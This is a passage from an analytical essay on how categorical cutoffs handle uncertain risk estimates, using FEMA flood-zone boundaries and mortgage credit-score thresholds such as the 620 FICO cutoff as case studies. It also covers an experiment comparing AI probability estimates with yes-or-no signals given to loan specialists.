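The discharge is uncertain even where the records are good. The French Broad River at Asheville, North Carolina, had 85 years of records, the longest series in the study. Within the confidence limits, the estimated 100-year flood there could be anything from a 50-year to a 180-year flood, which means its annual chance could be anywhere from 2% to about 0.6%.

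The National Academies committee estimated the sampling error in the 1% water level at 31 gauges in North Carolina and Florida, which had an average of 54 years of records. At 30 of the gauges, the error averaged about a foot and ranged from 0.3 to 2.4 feet. At the other, it was 5.6 feet. The committee concluded that no method can determine the level to within less than about a foot, and that the error must be larger where there is no gauge. It called the analysis indicative because it covered only 31 of the roughly 27,000 gauges with records in the United States.

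A one-foot change in water level moves the flood zone boundary much farther on flat land than in a steep valley. For three stretches of river, the committee also tested discharges at the upper and lower limits of the regression equation's prediction error, which was 42% to 47% in these areas. The last column below shows the total range in water level multiplied by the boundary's sideways shift per foot.

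| River | Terrain | Shift per foot of water | Level at upper limit | Level at lower limit | Approximate width of uncertain strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahoskie Creek | Coastal plain | 42 ft | +0.7 ft | −2.5 ft | 135 ft |
| Long Creek | Rolling hills | 10 ft | +1.9 ft | −2.7 ft | 45 ft |
| Swannanoa River | Mountains | 8 ft | +0.7 ft | −5.0 ft | 45 ft |

The equation's central estimate agreed well with the other methods on these rivers. The strips therefore indicate how far off a boundary could be on a similar river where nobody can check the equation against a gauge.

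The biggest errors came from the ground elevation data. The committee compared lidar, which measures ground height with a laser from an aircraft, with an older national elevation dataset. At Long Creek, the older data misplaced the stream and gave a base flood level about 21 feet higher than lidar did. On the other two rivers, the two datasets gave similar average flood levels but differed by up to 10 feet at particular points.

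Yet the total area of the zone hardly changed on those two rivers. At Ahoskie Creek, it was 1,756 acres with a detailed lidar study and 1,744 with an approximate study. On the Swannanoa, it was 485 acres with the detailed study and 490 with the approximate one. An auditor who compared only the acreage would have approved the poorer maps, because the land they wrongly included roughly equaled the land they wrongly left out. Overpredictions and underpredictions within a wide bin cancel in the same way.

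In the early years of the programme, the ground heights on many maps were accurate only to about five feet, according to the *2018 Annual Report* (2019) of the Technical Mapping Advisory Council, an expert panel that Congress created to advise FEMA. On land as flat as the banks of Ahoskie Creek, a five-foot difference in height corresponds to about 210 feet of horizontal distance. FEMA now typically requires accuracy of one to two feet. But it still draws the boundary from a single figure, the mean of the possible flood levels, and the council warns that the precise boundaries on digital maps can give users a false sense of certainty. The calculation also assumes that debris won't block bridges and culverts, and that past records are a good guide to future floods.

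FEMA also calculates a more cautious flood estimate for its river studies, called the "1% plus". *Quantification of uncertainties in the 100 year flow at an ungaged site* quotes the agency's definition. If the discharge comes from a regression equation, engineers add the equation's average prediction error. If it comes from a gauge or a rainfall model, they use the upper 84% confidence limit, which is about one standard deviation above the mean if the errors follow a bell curve. For a river in the North Carolina hills that drains 100 square miles, the National Academies give a 1% discharge of 13,250 cubic feet per second and a prediction error of 47%, so the "1% plus" discharge would be about 19,500. FEMA supplies the resulting flood level as extra information, but the legal boundary is still based on the mean estimate.

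### What depends on the line

The line determines where the insurance rule for federally backed mortgages applies and where towns and counties in the national insurance programme must enforce building rules. New buildings inside the zone generally have to stand above the base flood elevation. The Association of State Floodplain Managers' *FEMA's National Flood Mapping Program and the Importance of Flood Hazard Identification* (2025) estimates that people consult the maps 20 to 30 million times a year to find out whether a property needs insurance. Local officials also check the maps before issuing building permits, and in 2024 they issued permits for nearly 4,000 new homes a day.

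Despite the insurance rule, only about 30% of households in the highest-risk areas have flood insurance, according to *The Long Road to Adoption* (Wilson and Kousky, 2019). The rule exempts owners without a mortgage, and researchers disagree about how strictly lenders enforce it for everyone else.

Owners outside the zone often assume they face no risk because no rule applies to them. The advisory council calls this a pervasive misconception and attributes it to the legal need to classify every building as inside or outside the zone. Experts interviewed for ABC13 Houston's *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance* (2026) made the same complaint.

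Some areas have no flood map. The floodplain managers say that maps cover only about a third of the country's 3.5 million miles of streams, rivers and coastlines. The Associated Press's *No maps, no insurance* (2026) describes owners at Black Lake in rural Michigan, where one family had bought a cabin after hearing that it wasn't in a flood zone. A retired couple there had tried to buy flood insurance 14 years earlier and learned that they couldn't get it. "Not in a flood zone" can mean that engineers calculated a low risk or that nobody has calculated the risk, and a buyer can't tell which from the phrase alone.

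### Floods outside the zone

Helena Garcia and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill reconstructed 78 floods in their state between 1996 and 2020. Their 2025 study covered about three-quarters of the state's land and included many small storms and 18 federally declared disasters, according to WFAE's *FEMA floodplains determine who must get insurance. NC's are insufficient* (2025). Existing records miss many floods because uninsured owners don't file claims. The researchers filled this gap with a machine-learning model that uses a building's surroundings and what happened to nearby buildings to infer whether it flooded.

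Government Technology's *Study* reports that researchers counted more than 90,000 flooded buildings in North Carolina, and that over 38,000 of them, about 43%, stood outside the high-risk zone. Antonia Sebastian, one of the researchers, said she wasn't shocked, because a third or more of flood damage nationally happens outside the zones. In one Texas community the share was about 75% between 1999 and 2009. The North Carolina figure is partly a model's estimate, so it depends on how well the model identifies which uninsured buildings flooded.

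The map's probabilities could be right even if 43% were an exact count, because far more buildings stand outside the zone than inside it. In 2019 the national maps had about 6.7 million residential properties inside and 109.6 million outside. If the average annual chance of flooding were 2% inside and 0.1% outside, both of which fit the definitions, about 133,000 properties inside and 110,000 outside would flood in an average year. In this example, 45% of the flooded properties are outside the zone even though every property is classified correctly.

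A proper test would compare flood rates. Over 25 years, a building with a 1% annual chance of flooding has a 22% chance of flooding at least once. If the map is right, more than 22% of the buildings inside the zone should have flooded in that time, and fewer than 22% of those outside it. Buildings just outside the line would be a much more informative test than the average for all buildings outside, since most of those are far from any river. If 40% of the buildings just outside had flooded, the map's probabilities there would almost certainly be too low.

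Such a test would have to use the map in force at the time of each flood. One hurricane can flood thousands of buildings, so 90,000 flooded buildings in one state amount to far fewer than 90,000 independent observations. The test would therefore also need floods from many rivers and storms.

### A million in, 2.4 million out

FEMA began replacing its paper maps with digital ones on a large scale in the mid-2000s. *Flood Risk Mapping and the Distributional Impacts of Climate Information* (Weill, 2023) compared the old and new boundaries for the same set of homes, so that new construction couldn't affect the result. Among properties that both sets of maps covered, the new maps moved about 1 million into the high-risk zone and 2.4 million out of it, reducing the number in the zone from 6.3 million to 4.9 million.

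The flood zone's total area grew by about 6%, but its perimeter grew by 37% because finer data let engineers draw more intricate boundaries around high ground. More homes may now be close to a boundary, where a small error can change their category.

Weill checked the changes against a model from First Street, which estimates flood risk for every property in the contiguous United States. By that standard, FEMA was right about 1.7 million of the 2.4 million removals and about half of the additions. The larger problem was that FEMA had left 5.2 million properties outside the flood zone both times, although First Street's model put them inside.

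These counts judge FEMA's maps by assuming that First Street's model is correct. First Street's model includes flooding from heavy rain and allows for climate change, while FEMA's maps mostly leave out rain-driven floods and rely on historical data. Many of the 5.2 million properties are at risk mainly from rain, so FEMA's engineers may have estimated the risk from rivers correctly and still given the owner a misleading label. Researchers have tested the modelling behind First Street's estimates against past floods, which is good evidence that FEMA's zone is too small overall but weaker evidence for the exact number.

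Fortune's *About 6 million more U.S. homes are at risk of flooding* (2026) reports an estimate lower than the gap of about 8 million properties implied by Weill's national totals. Wilson and Kousky cite a 2018 estimate that 41 million people live in the path of a 1% flood, compared with 13 million on FEMA's maps. But the 41 million figure comes from the same line of models as First Street's, so it isn't independent confirmation.

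Weill also measured how a change of category affects whether people buy insurance. Neighbourhoods received their new maps in different years, so he could compare places that had a new map with places still waiting for one. For every five properties that FEMA moved into the zone, about one household bought insurance, and for every five it moved out, about one dropped it. FEMA moved more properties out than in, and Weill estimates that the new maps therefore reduced the number of policies by about 100,000.

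In some places FEMA put the old boundaries online without changing them. Residents no longer had to find the right sheet of a paper map, but the easier access had no detectable effect on insurance. People did respond when their category changed. Part of that response was presumably compulsory, since lenders enforce the insurance requirement inside the zone. But when FEMA moved properties into the zone, some neighbours who remained outside also bought insurance, though no rule required them to.

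Weill found that homes in neighbourhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents were more likely to leave the flood zone, even when compared with homes that had similar types of risk on First Street's model. FEMA was also more likely to have wrongly left these homes out, by that model's standard. Insurance coverage fell most in the same neighbourhoods.

### Slow to enter, quick to leave

Congress told FEMA to review its flood maps every five years. Wilson and Kousky report that in 2017, 63% of communities had maps more than five years old, and some maps dated from the start of the programme more than 40 years earlier. An update typically takes three to five years, so a new map can be nearly due for review when it takes effect. A serious flood does not by itself trigger a new study.

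The longest delays come after engineers finish a preliminary map. Wilson and Kousky followed 181 counties and other jurisdictions that completed the next stage, adoption, between June 2014 and 2017. Adoption took 531 days on average, and more than 659 days in a quarter of cases. In Plymouth County, Massachusetts, it took 1,028 days. The true average is probably higher, because the sample left out cases that were still unresolved. After this stage, communities have another six months to change their building rules before the new map takes effect.

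The backlog of old maps is an example of category persistence, since nobody has reviewed the evidence. The delay in adopting new maps is different, because FEMA already has a newer estimate but keeps the old category in force so that people can examine and dispute the new one. Some of these disputes improve the map, but for someone buying a house in the meantime, the official category is just as out of date.

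A community has 90 days to appeal against a preliminary map and must support the appeal with technical evidence. Of 332 jurisdictions that went through the appeal stage, 96 won a revision. These were richer and better educated than average, though income no longer predicted a revision once the researchers controlled for factors such as education and being on the coast. The researchers couldn't distinguish communities that lost an appeal from those that never made one, so the pattern may reflect who can afford engineers more than how FEMA judges the evidence.

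Owners can also ask FEMA to remove a single property from a flood zone through a letter of map amendment or a similar letter of revision. The political scientist Sarah Pralle found that FEMA approves about 90% of amendment requests. She and Devin Lea examined more than 20,000 buildings that had been removed from flood zones and found that removals were more common in areas with newer, more valuable homes and more white residents.

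Preparing a request to be removed from a flood zone costs money, and owners have little reason to apply unless a survey already favours them, so a 90% approval rate doesn't show that FEMA is careless. The problem is that hardly any owners outside the zone have a reason to ask to be added. If they learn that their house is at risk, they can buy insurance without telling FEMA, while joining the zone would bring new obligations and might lower the price of the house.

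Suppose a map wrongly puts 100 safe houses inside the flood zone and wrongly leaves 100 risky ones outside. Owners inside the zone pay for surveys, and FEMA correctly removes 60 of the safe houses. These removals make the map more accurate by reducing its errors from 200 to 140, but 100 of the remaining errors understate the risk, whereas before the errors were evenly split.

The official threshold is a 1% annual chance of flooding both for adding a house to the zone and for removing it, but the process creates hysteresis in practice. Adding a house usually takes a new study of the river and years to adopt the new map, while removing one takes evidence about that property alone. This makes it easier to lose the label that requires protection, whereas the two thresholds on the UN's list of poor countries keep countries from losing support too soon.

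### Camp Mystic

Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas, used these appeals several times. FEMA put the camp in the high-risk zone in 2011. *Camp Mystic appealed to remove buildings from FEMA's 100-year flood map* (Foley, Keller and Mustian, 2025) reports that the agency removed 15 buildings at the original site from the zone in 2013, and 15 more at a newer site nearby in 2019 and 2020. On 4 July 2025, a flood swept through the camp before dawn and killed at least 27 campers and counsellors, as well as the camp's owner. The original site suffered most of the damage.

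Nothing in the records shows that the removals caused these deaths. The zone determines insurance and building requirements, not warnings or evacuation, and the county had no warning system. Experts told Foley and colleagues that the flood was far more severe than a 1% event. Chris Steubing, who heads an association of Texas floodplain managers, said buildings two or three feet higher might still have been swept away.

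By the camp's own revised calculations, some of the exempted buildings were within two feet of the flood plain, which Pralle said left almost no room for error. If those two feet are a difference in height, the National Academies' figures support her, because sampling error alone was as much as 2.4 feet at gauges with long records. After the letters exempted them, buildings just above the calculated flood level had the same official category as a building on a hilltop.

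First Street's model also showed nearly all of the original site at risk in a 1% flood. It showed most of the newer site at risk too, because it accounted for heavy rain running into a creek that FEMA's map didn't mark as a hazard.

FEMA replied that its maps are snapshots in time and "are not predictions of where it will flood". No map can predict a particular flood, but FEMA defines the boundary by a 1% annual chance of flooding, and anyone with enough flood records can check that estimate.

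### A graded price and a single line

Insurance premiums used to jump at the flood zone boundary. Under Risk Rating 2.0, which FEMA introduced in 2021, they depend on each property's distance from water, the likely frequency and type of flooding, the height of its lowest floor, its past claims and the cost of rebuilding it. Premiums are now based on something like a score, but the obligation to buy insurance still depends on the category, because the law and the maps kept the 1% line. A household just outside that line can therefore receive a quote that reflects a substantial risk without being required to buy the insurance.

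In 2023 the Technical Mapping Advisory Council recommended drawing the insurance zone at the 95% confidence limit of the 1% flood instead of the mean, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *TMAC Recommends Big Changes for How Special Flood Hazard Area is Defined*. A second, larger zone, which would allow for future conditions, would determine where building rules apply. In its *TMAC Annual Report 2023*, the council predicted controversy because the change could require many more households to buy insurance.

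Comparing the costs of setting a flood level too low and too high helps to explain the proposal. If each foot too low costs U and each foot too high costs O, the expected cost is lowest at the confidence level U / (U + O). Today's maps use a 50% limit, which the Association of State Floodplain Managers describes as a compromise from the programme's early days. That limit is best only if the two errors are equally costly. A 95% limit implies that a foot too low is 19 times as costly as a foot too high. That ratio may be too high, but equal costs are hard to defend when one error means an unnecessary premium and the other an uninsured, flooded house.

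With the cautious line, the zone would include more houses whose true annual chance of flooding is below 1%, and it would grow most where records are poor. An owner might have to buy insurance mainly because the nearby river had no gauge.

FEMA's more ambitious plan was to publish degrees of flood risk. In its 2020 fact sheet, *The Future of Flood Risk Data (FFRD)*, it promised a "shift from binary to graduated risk analysis". The floodplain managers say the data would cover floods expected as often as every five years and as rarely as every 2,000, and would include rain and the failure of dams and levees. They expected three pilot projects to finish in 2025 and 2026.

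The plan's future is uncertain. The Trump administration disbanded the advisory council in January 2025, before it could publish its 2024 report. According to Undark's *U.S. Flood Risk Maps Are Badly Outdated, But Trump Slows Reforms*, FEMA also reorganised the office responsible for risk information, told staff to stop work on future climate risks and lost at least a quarter of its workforce. It isn't clear how these changes have affected the graduated data, and that uncertainty worried one former council member more than the loss of the council. In August 2026 FEMA told ABC News that it was revising some of its existing maps and that a revision takes at least 18 months.

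### The case for a line, and the trouble with gradations

The Association of State Floodplain Managers argues that the government still needs its own flood maps, even if First Street can estimate the risk to every house cheaply, because a map with legal force has to meet other requirements. Anyone can obtain the data behind a FEMA study, rerun the model and challenge the result. A licensed engineer certifies the work and is liable for it. Private companies keep much of their method secret and can change it without notice, and First Street's policy is generally not to revise a property's score because its owner disputes it. Risk Rating 2.0 also relies partly on private models, and the association says their secrecy has already caused public and political concern.

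This is a strong argument for an open process but a weaker one for publishing only the line. The association's members include many of the officials who use the maps, and they know what a building permit requires. In a table comparing engineering models with AI models, the association says the engineering models communicate error and uncertainty. The engineers may well calculate the uncertainty, but a homeowner looking at the official boundary sees none of it. An open, certified study could produce both a legal line and a range around it, and the association supports the graduated data project.

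The advisory council proposed a modest version of this in its 2018 report. FEMA would keep the legal line but shade a band around it, between the upper and lower estimates of where the 1% flood would reach. The council also suggested that if an appeal produced a flood level within one standard deviation of FEMA's, the agency should treat it as confirming the original estimate. Someone whose survey came out slightly lower could then no longer win a revision because of a difference that might be due to chance.

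People can misread a band as well. The Technical Mapping Advisory Council cautioned that the band's outer edge would mark only the likely limit of the 1% flood, and that larger floods would go beyond it. A homeowner just outside the band could feel as safe as one just outside the line does now. The council also feared that some people would use the uncertainty to argue for a smaller insurance zone or weaker building rules.

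FEMA's existing maps give some support to this worry. They already have a middle category, the band between 0.2% and 1%, yet people still believe that floods happen only inside the high-risk zone. More detail might also do little if no decisions depend on it, though Weill's finding about digital maps is only indirect evidence, because those maps made the old categories easier to find without adding gradations. The council recommended that FEMA show the shaded band to the public and test how people understood it before making it standard.

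## Credit score cutoffs in lending

A lender sets its cutoff at a credit score, whereas FEMA sets its cutoff at a published probability. Most borrowers can look up their score, but few could convert it into a chance of default. The default risk at a given score also changes from year to year, so a cutoff that once excluded borrowers with a 10% risk may later admit them.

### From a score to a chance of default

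The best-known American credit score is FICO, from the company Fair Isaac. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010), which uses FICO to study mortgages, describes it as a ranking. A higher score means a lower probability of credit trouble, from one missed payment to bankruptcy, in the next two years. Nearly everyone scores between 500 and 800. The calculation uses a person's credit history but not their income or savings.

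Score developers commonly work with odds, the number of people who repay for each one who defaults, and add a fixed number of points each time the odds double. Suppose a score of 620 means odds of 9 to 1, and every 20 points double them:

odds at score s = 9 × 2^((s − 620)/20).

The chance of default is then 10% at 620, about 5% at 640 and under 3% at 660. At 600, it is 18%.

Suppose a recession halves the odds of repayment at every score. The scores still rank borrowers as well as before, but the chance of default at 620 is now 18%, and a lender that wants to keep it below 10% has to raise its cutoff to 640. If nobody reviews the cutoff, it stays at 620, which is an example of category persistence.

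Before the financial crisis, the average FICO score among subprime borrowers who didn't have to document their income rose from 630 in 2001 to 655 in 2006, according to Keys and colleagues. Yet the average default rate across scores, measured 10 to 15 months after the loan, rose from 7.8% for loans made in 2005 to 15.5% for those made in 2006. House prices had stopped rising, and a score based on someone's past payments couldn't reflect that.

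The two-year horizon is another limitation, because mortgages last much longer. Researchers at Freddie Mac found in 1993 that the score's predictive power fell by about a quarter when they looked three to five years ahead.

### From a score to a decision

The simplest policy is to approve everyone who scores above a cutoff. The best cutoff depends on how many good loans it takes to pay for a bad one. *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All* (Meursault, Moulton and colleagues, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2022) puts the number as high as six for credit cards aimed at people with good credit and closer to three for subprime cards. By the cost rule, a lender should refuse anyone whose chance of default is above 1/7, or about 14%, for the first kind of card and above 1/4 for the second. On the invented scale, these cutoffs are scores of about 608 and 588.

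A lender can also charge riskier borrowers more, usually in tiers. If one tier covers credit scores from 620 to 659, borrowers at the bottom have a 10% chance of default and those at the top less than 3%, but they all pay the same surcharge. The borrower at 659 therefore pays for some of the risk of the borrower at 620, and would pay a lower surcharge with one more point.

Lenders also use cutoffs to decide how closely to examine an application. The most studied cutoff in American lending, a credit score of 620, began this way. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, describe a 1995 letter to lenders from Freddie Mac, which, like Fannie Mae, is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Freddie Mac asked lenders to do a basic review of borrowers with scores above 660 and to examine every aspect of the credit history of those between 620 and 660.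 Lenders were to review borrowers below 620 in particular detail and treat the score as a strong warning. Fannie Mae set similar levels. It had found that borrowers at 620 or below were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. Both companies still bought loans below 620 if the lender found good enough reasons to approve them.

### The jump at 620

People who score 619 and 620 are almost identical risks, and the number of Americans at each score changes smoothly. If something about their loans changes abruptly at 620, the likely cause is that lenders or investors treat the two groups differently. Regression discontinuity, the method in both of the main studies of this cutoff, measures the size of the change. The researcher fits one smooth curve to the results below 620 and another to the results from 620 upwards, then measures the gap between the curves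 where they meet the cutoff:

Y = α + βT + f(score) + T × g(score) + error.

Y is the outcome, such as the default rate. T is 1 for scores of 620 and above and 0 for scores below, f and g set the shapes of the curves, and β is the size of the jump at 620 when scores are re-centred so that 620 is zero. The method can show that there is a jump at 620, but the researcher still has to establish what causes it.

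Keys and colleagues studied more than a million subprime home-purchase loans that lenders made from 2001 to 2006 and sold to investors. Among loans with little or no documentation, about twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below. The loans just above 620 also defaulted more often, although their borrowers had slightly better scores. Interest rates and the size of the loan relative to the house's value didn't jump at 620, so neither could explain the difference in defaults.

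Their explanation was that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers who scored 620 or above, so a lender could expect to pass on the risk and had less reason to check things the score doesn't show, such as whether a borrower's job was secure. Two other results fit this explanation. The number of fully documented loans also doubled at their cutoff of 600, but defaults didn't jump, which is what one would expect if the paperwork left lenders less to discover. The jumps at 620 also shrank when Georgia and New Jersey passed strict lending laws, which on this account made loans harder to resell, and returned after the states relaxed those laws.

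Bubb and Kaufman had data that included loans the lenders had kept, so they could check whether the share of loans sold rose at 620. They examined "jumbo" loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, separately from smaller loans.

| | Keys and colleagues | Bubb and Kaufman, smaller loans | Bubb and Kaufman, jumbo loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Low-documentation subprime, 2001–2006 | All documentation levels, 2003–2007 | All documentation levels, 2003–2007 |
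| Number of loans | About 110% higher at 620 | Large jump at 620 | 1,530 at 619 and 3,238 at 620 |
| Default rate | Up 0.5 to 1 point, on an average near 5% | Up 3.3 points, on a base of 23.2% | Up 3.4 points |
| Share of loans sold | Unknown, because the data contained only sold loans | Down 0.6 points | Up 2.0 points, from 80.7% |

The default rates aren't directly comparable, since Keys and colleagues followed loans for up to two years and Bubb and Kaufman for three. The last row matters most. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans at a score of 619 and sells 90, and makes 200 at 620 and sells 180. It sells twice as many loans at 620, but its chance of being left with any given loan is 10% at both scores, so its incentive to be careful is the same.

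Bubb and Kaufman concluded that lenders were following the review rule. They show with a small model that such a rule can make sense and still produce more defaults above the score cutoff. Suppose each default costs $50,000, and a detailed review costs $1,000 and catches 40% of future defaulters. The review pays for itself only if the applicant's chance of default is above 5%. Of 1,000 applicants with a 5.1% chance, 51 would default. The review catches about 20 of them, so around 3.1% of the remaining loans go bad. Applicants with a 4.9% chance get no detailed review, so 4.9% of their loans go bad, even though these applicants were slightly safer to begin with.

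The two teams disputed almost every part of this. Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data that included bank-held loans and again found that resale affected screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share sold and the time taken to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman answered that the markets weren't separate, because 18% of the smaller loans had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times. They also objected to studying low-documentation loans alone, because deciding how much paperwork to ask for is part of screening. They added that the state laws restricted risky lending directly and, in their data, had no effect on the share of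 loans sold.

The evidence favours Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the cutoff. The letters told lenders to review applicants differently at 620 and 660, and defaults also jumped at 660, where the share of loans sold did not rise. Lenders kept both cutoffs in 2008 and 2009, after private investors had stopped buying. Planning to sell loans could still have made lenders careless at every score before the crisis, and comparing loans at 619 and 620 wouldn't detect that.

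Who is responsible for the extra defaults depends on which explanation is right. If Keys and colleagues are right, lenders neglected their work because someone else would bear the loss, and the remedy is to make them keep part of the risk. Congress took this approach in 2010, requiring firms that make or package mortgages to keep a 5% interest in many of them. If Bubb and Kaufman are right, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided where detailed review should stop, and the extra defaults just above the line were a foreseeable result of that decision. If a loan to a borrower with a score of 625 went bad, the lender could fairly say it had done the review the buyer asked for.

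The jump also makes the score harder to audit. Someone who checked the funded loans around 620 would find that higher scores went with more defaults, much as in the reversed band, and might blame Fair Isaac. But the score could have ranked the applicants correctly, since lenders changed the outcomes by treating applicants on either side of 620 differently. A bin from 600 to 640 would hide the jump itself.

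### Fannie Mae's rule since 2025

On 16 November 2025, Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for new applications in Desktop Underwriter, its automated system, according to its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025). In the 1990s, 620 had only been the threshold for the most detailed review, but it had become a true minimum by the time Fannie Mae dropped it.

Minimum scores still apply to some loans. Under Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (4 November 2026), manually underwritten loans need a score of at least 620 with a fixed interest rate and 640 with an adjustable one, with some exceptions. Loans that a federal agency insures or guarantees also need 620. Other companies in the lending chain can keep stricter rules. Pennymac, which buys mortgages, followed Fannie Mae's change in most cases but still required 620 for one type of refinancing (*Announcement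 25-119*).

Desktop Underwriter still has a threshold. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) explain that a "minimum credit risk standard" within the system's risk assessment replaced the 620 rule. This may well be an improvement, since the system analyses the full credit report along with the rest of the application, and a borrower with a score of 610 and large savings no longer fails automatically. But anyone could look up the old threshold, whereas the release notes refer lenders to a list of the factors in the new assessment and give no number that an applicant could aim for.

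The credit score still affects the price of a loan, because Fannie Mae adjusts what it charges partly by score. Lenders can now use either classic FICO or a competitor, VantageScore 4.0. *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have unified the pricing for the two. If the same prices apply to the same scores, a 700 should carry about the same risk under both models. Otherwise, the lender's choice of model could change the price for the same borrower.

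### The same cutoff, unequal errors

A shared cutoff can produce more errors for one group than another even if the scores are perfectly calibrated for both. One reason is thin credit files, which have few accounts or a short history and so give a model little information. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in 2021 that credit scores are noisier for minority borrowers.

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 20 would default, and the lender approves anyone with a chance of default below 20%.

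| | Thick files | Thin files |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants below the cutoff | 80, each with a 5% chance | 60, each with a 10% chance |
| Applicants above the cutoff | 20, each with an 80% chance | 40, each with a 35% chance |
| Approved, of the 80 who would repay | 76 (95%) | 54 (68%) |
| Approved, of the 20 who would default | 4 (20%) | 6 (30%) |

The two groups are equally creditworthy, and the probabilities are right in every cell, so a calibration check for each group would show no problem. But the scores for thin files have less resolution, so the lender turns away 26 good borrowers with thin files and four in the other group.

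Meursault and colleagues looked for this pattern in lower-income neighbourhoods, defined as census tracts where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's. They trained models on a sample of American credit records from 2000 to 2021 to predict whether someone would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. They then chose the single cutoff that maximized simulated profit, assuming a default cost four times what a good loan earned. In the most recent data, that cutoff approved 91% of creditworthy people in other neighbourhoods but only 85% in lower-income ones.

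A higher default rate in lower-income areas could produce some of this gap without any extra noise in the scores. But higher risk alone should also make future defaulters there less likely to be approved, and at a given cutoff they were slightly more likely to be approved. Both kinds of error were more common in lower-income areas, as in the example, which suggests that the scores are worse at separating people who will repay from people who will default there.

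The paper then tried a lower cutoff for lower-income neighbourhoods, set so that 91% of creditworthy people would pass both there and in other neighbourhoods. A lender can do this with any score, without a new model. With the better of the two models, closing the gap reduced simulated profit by about 0.6%, while replacing a traditional model with the better one raised it by about 1%. A lender that made both changes could therefore earn slightly more. The profit figure measures how the model performs under an assumed ratio of costs, so it is weak evidence of what a real bank would earn.

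The lower cutoff admits more good borrowers from lower-income areas but also more people who will default, which hurts them as well as the bank. It doesn't make anyone's score more accurate. Better data on people with little credit history would help lenders reject fewer good borrowers and approve fewer people who will default. American law may also not allow separate cutoffs, because fair lending rules generally stop lenders from considering race or close proxies for it, typically including neighbourhood. If the law forbids separate cutoffs, a lender can't use them to correct unequal error rates, and the people who wrote the rules share responsibility for the single cutoff.

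### When a yes or no works better than a probability

The strongest evidence in favour of categories also comes from lending. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) had 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, each judge 50 simplified versions of real loan applications. The specialists earned a 10-cent bonus for every correct decision, which meant approving a loan that was repaid on time or denying one that wasn't.

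Each participant worked through five sets of ten loan applications. In one set they had no help. In another they saw an AI model's estimate of the probability that each applicant would repay. In the other three they learned only whether this estimate was above a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Probability | 69.8% |
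| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The signal at 50% beat the full probability by 4 percentage points, or by 2.9 after adjusting for differences between the applications. It also saved about three seconds per decision. The probability contains strictly more information, so a rational user would never do worse with it. The specialists did worse because they gave too much weight to their own impressions.

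Suppose a specialist approves loans when she thinks the chance of repayment is above 50%, and she reaches her estimate by averaging the model's prediction with her own guess. If the model predicts 55% and she guesses 40%, she gets 47.5% and denies the loan. If she sees only the label "above 50%", and applicants with that label repay 80% of the time on average, she gets 60% and approves it. The label makes a weak recommendation look as strong as the average one, which corrects for her habit of giving the model too little weight. But the label can also do harm. If the model predicts 95% and she guesses 10%, she would approve the loan after seeing the number (52.5%) but deny it after seeing the label (45%). In the experiment, the gains outweighed the losses.

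The signal's benefit depended on its threshold. At 30% and 70%, the signal was no better than the full probability, and accuracy was about the same as with no AI. The best threshold was 50% because the bonus treated both errors equally. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, as in the Philadelphia simulation, approval is profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 80%, and a signal with a 50% threshold would recommend many loans that lose money. The signal's designer has to know these costs, and a specialist who sees only the signal can't tell if the designer got them wrong.

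The specialists also had no useful information beyond the model's. The model was given everything on the application, and once its estimate was known, the specialists' own opinions didn't help to predict repayment. Following the model would have been right 82% of the time, so a lender free to automate the decision would have done better still by leaving the specialists out. Dreyfuss and Hoong are interested in cases where the law, or the risk of being sued, keeps a person in charge. If that person has met the applicant and learned something the model wasn't given, the difference between 51% and 95% matters, because good evidence should reverse the first much more easily than the second.

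Dreyfuss and Hoong's result may not hold for other tasks. They report that a study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which people recruited online checked facts, found no benefit from replacing the full probability with coarser information. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered their specialists a choice at the end, 69 wanted the probability, 45 wanted a yes-or-no signal and 35 wanted no AI. They estimate that choosing a threshold for each person based on past decisions would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points on average.

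### What a declined applicant learns

A US lender that turns someone down has to send an adverse action notice. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the notice must give the main reasons or explain how to ask for them, and it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that lowered the score, such as a short credit history or balances that are high relative to credit limits.

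Neither law requires the lender to reveal its cutoff. One accepted way to choose the reasons for a denial is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who scored at or just above the cutoff, then list the biggest shortfalls. Someone who missed by two points and someone who missed by 100 can therefore receive the same list. The first might qualify after paying down one card, while the second might need years, and neither can tell from the notice how far below the cutoff they scored.

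When Fannie Mae published a minimum score of 620, an applicant with a score of 612 could tell that she was eight points short. If Desktop Underwriter now rates her too risky, she has no published minimum to compare her score with. Her score may not even be the reason, because Fannie Mae describes credit scores as no longer integral to the system's risk assessment.

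## Credit ratings and the delay before a rating changes

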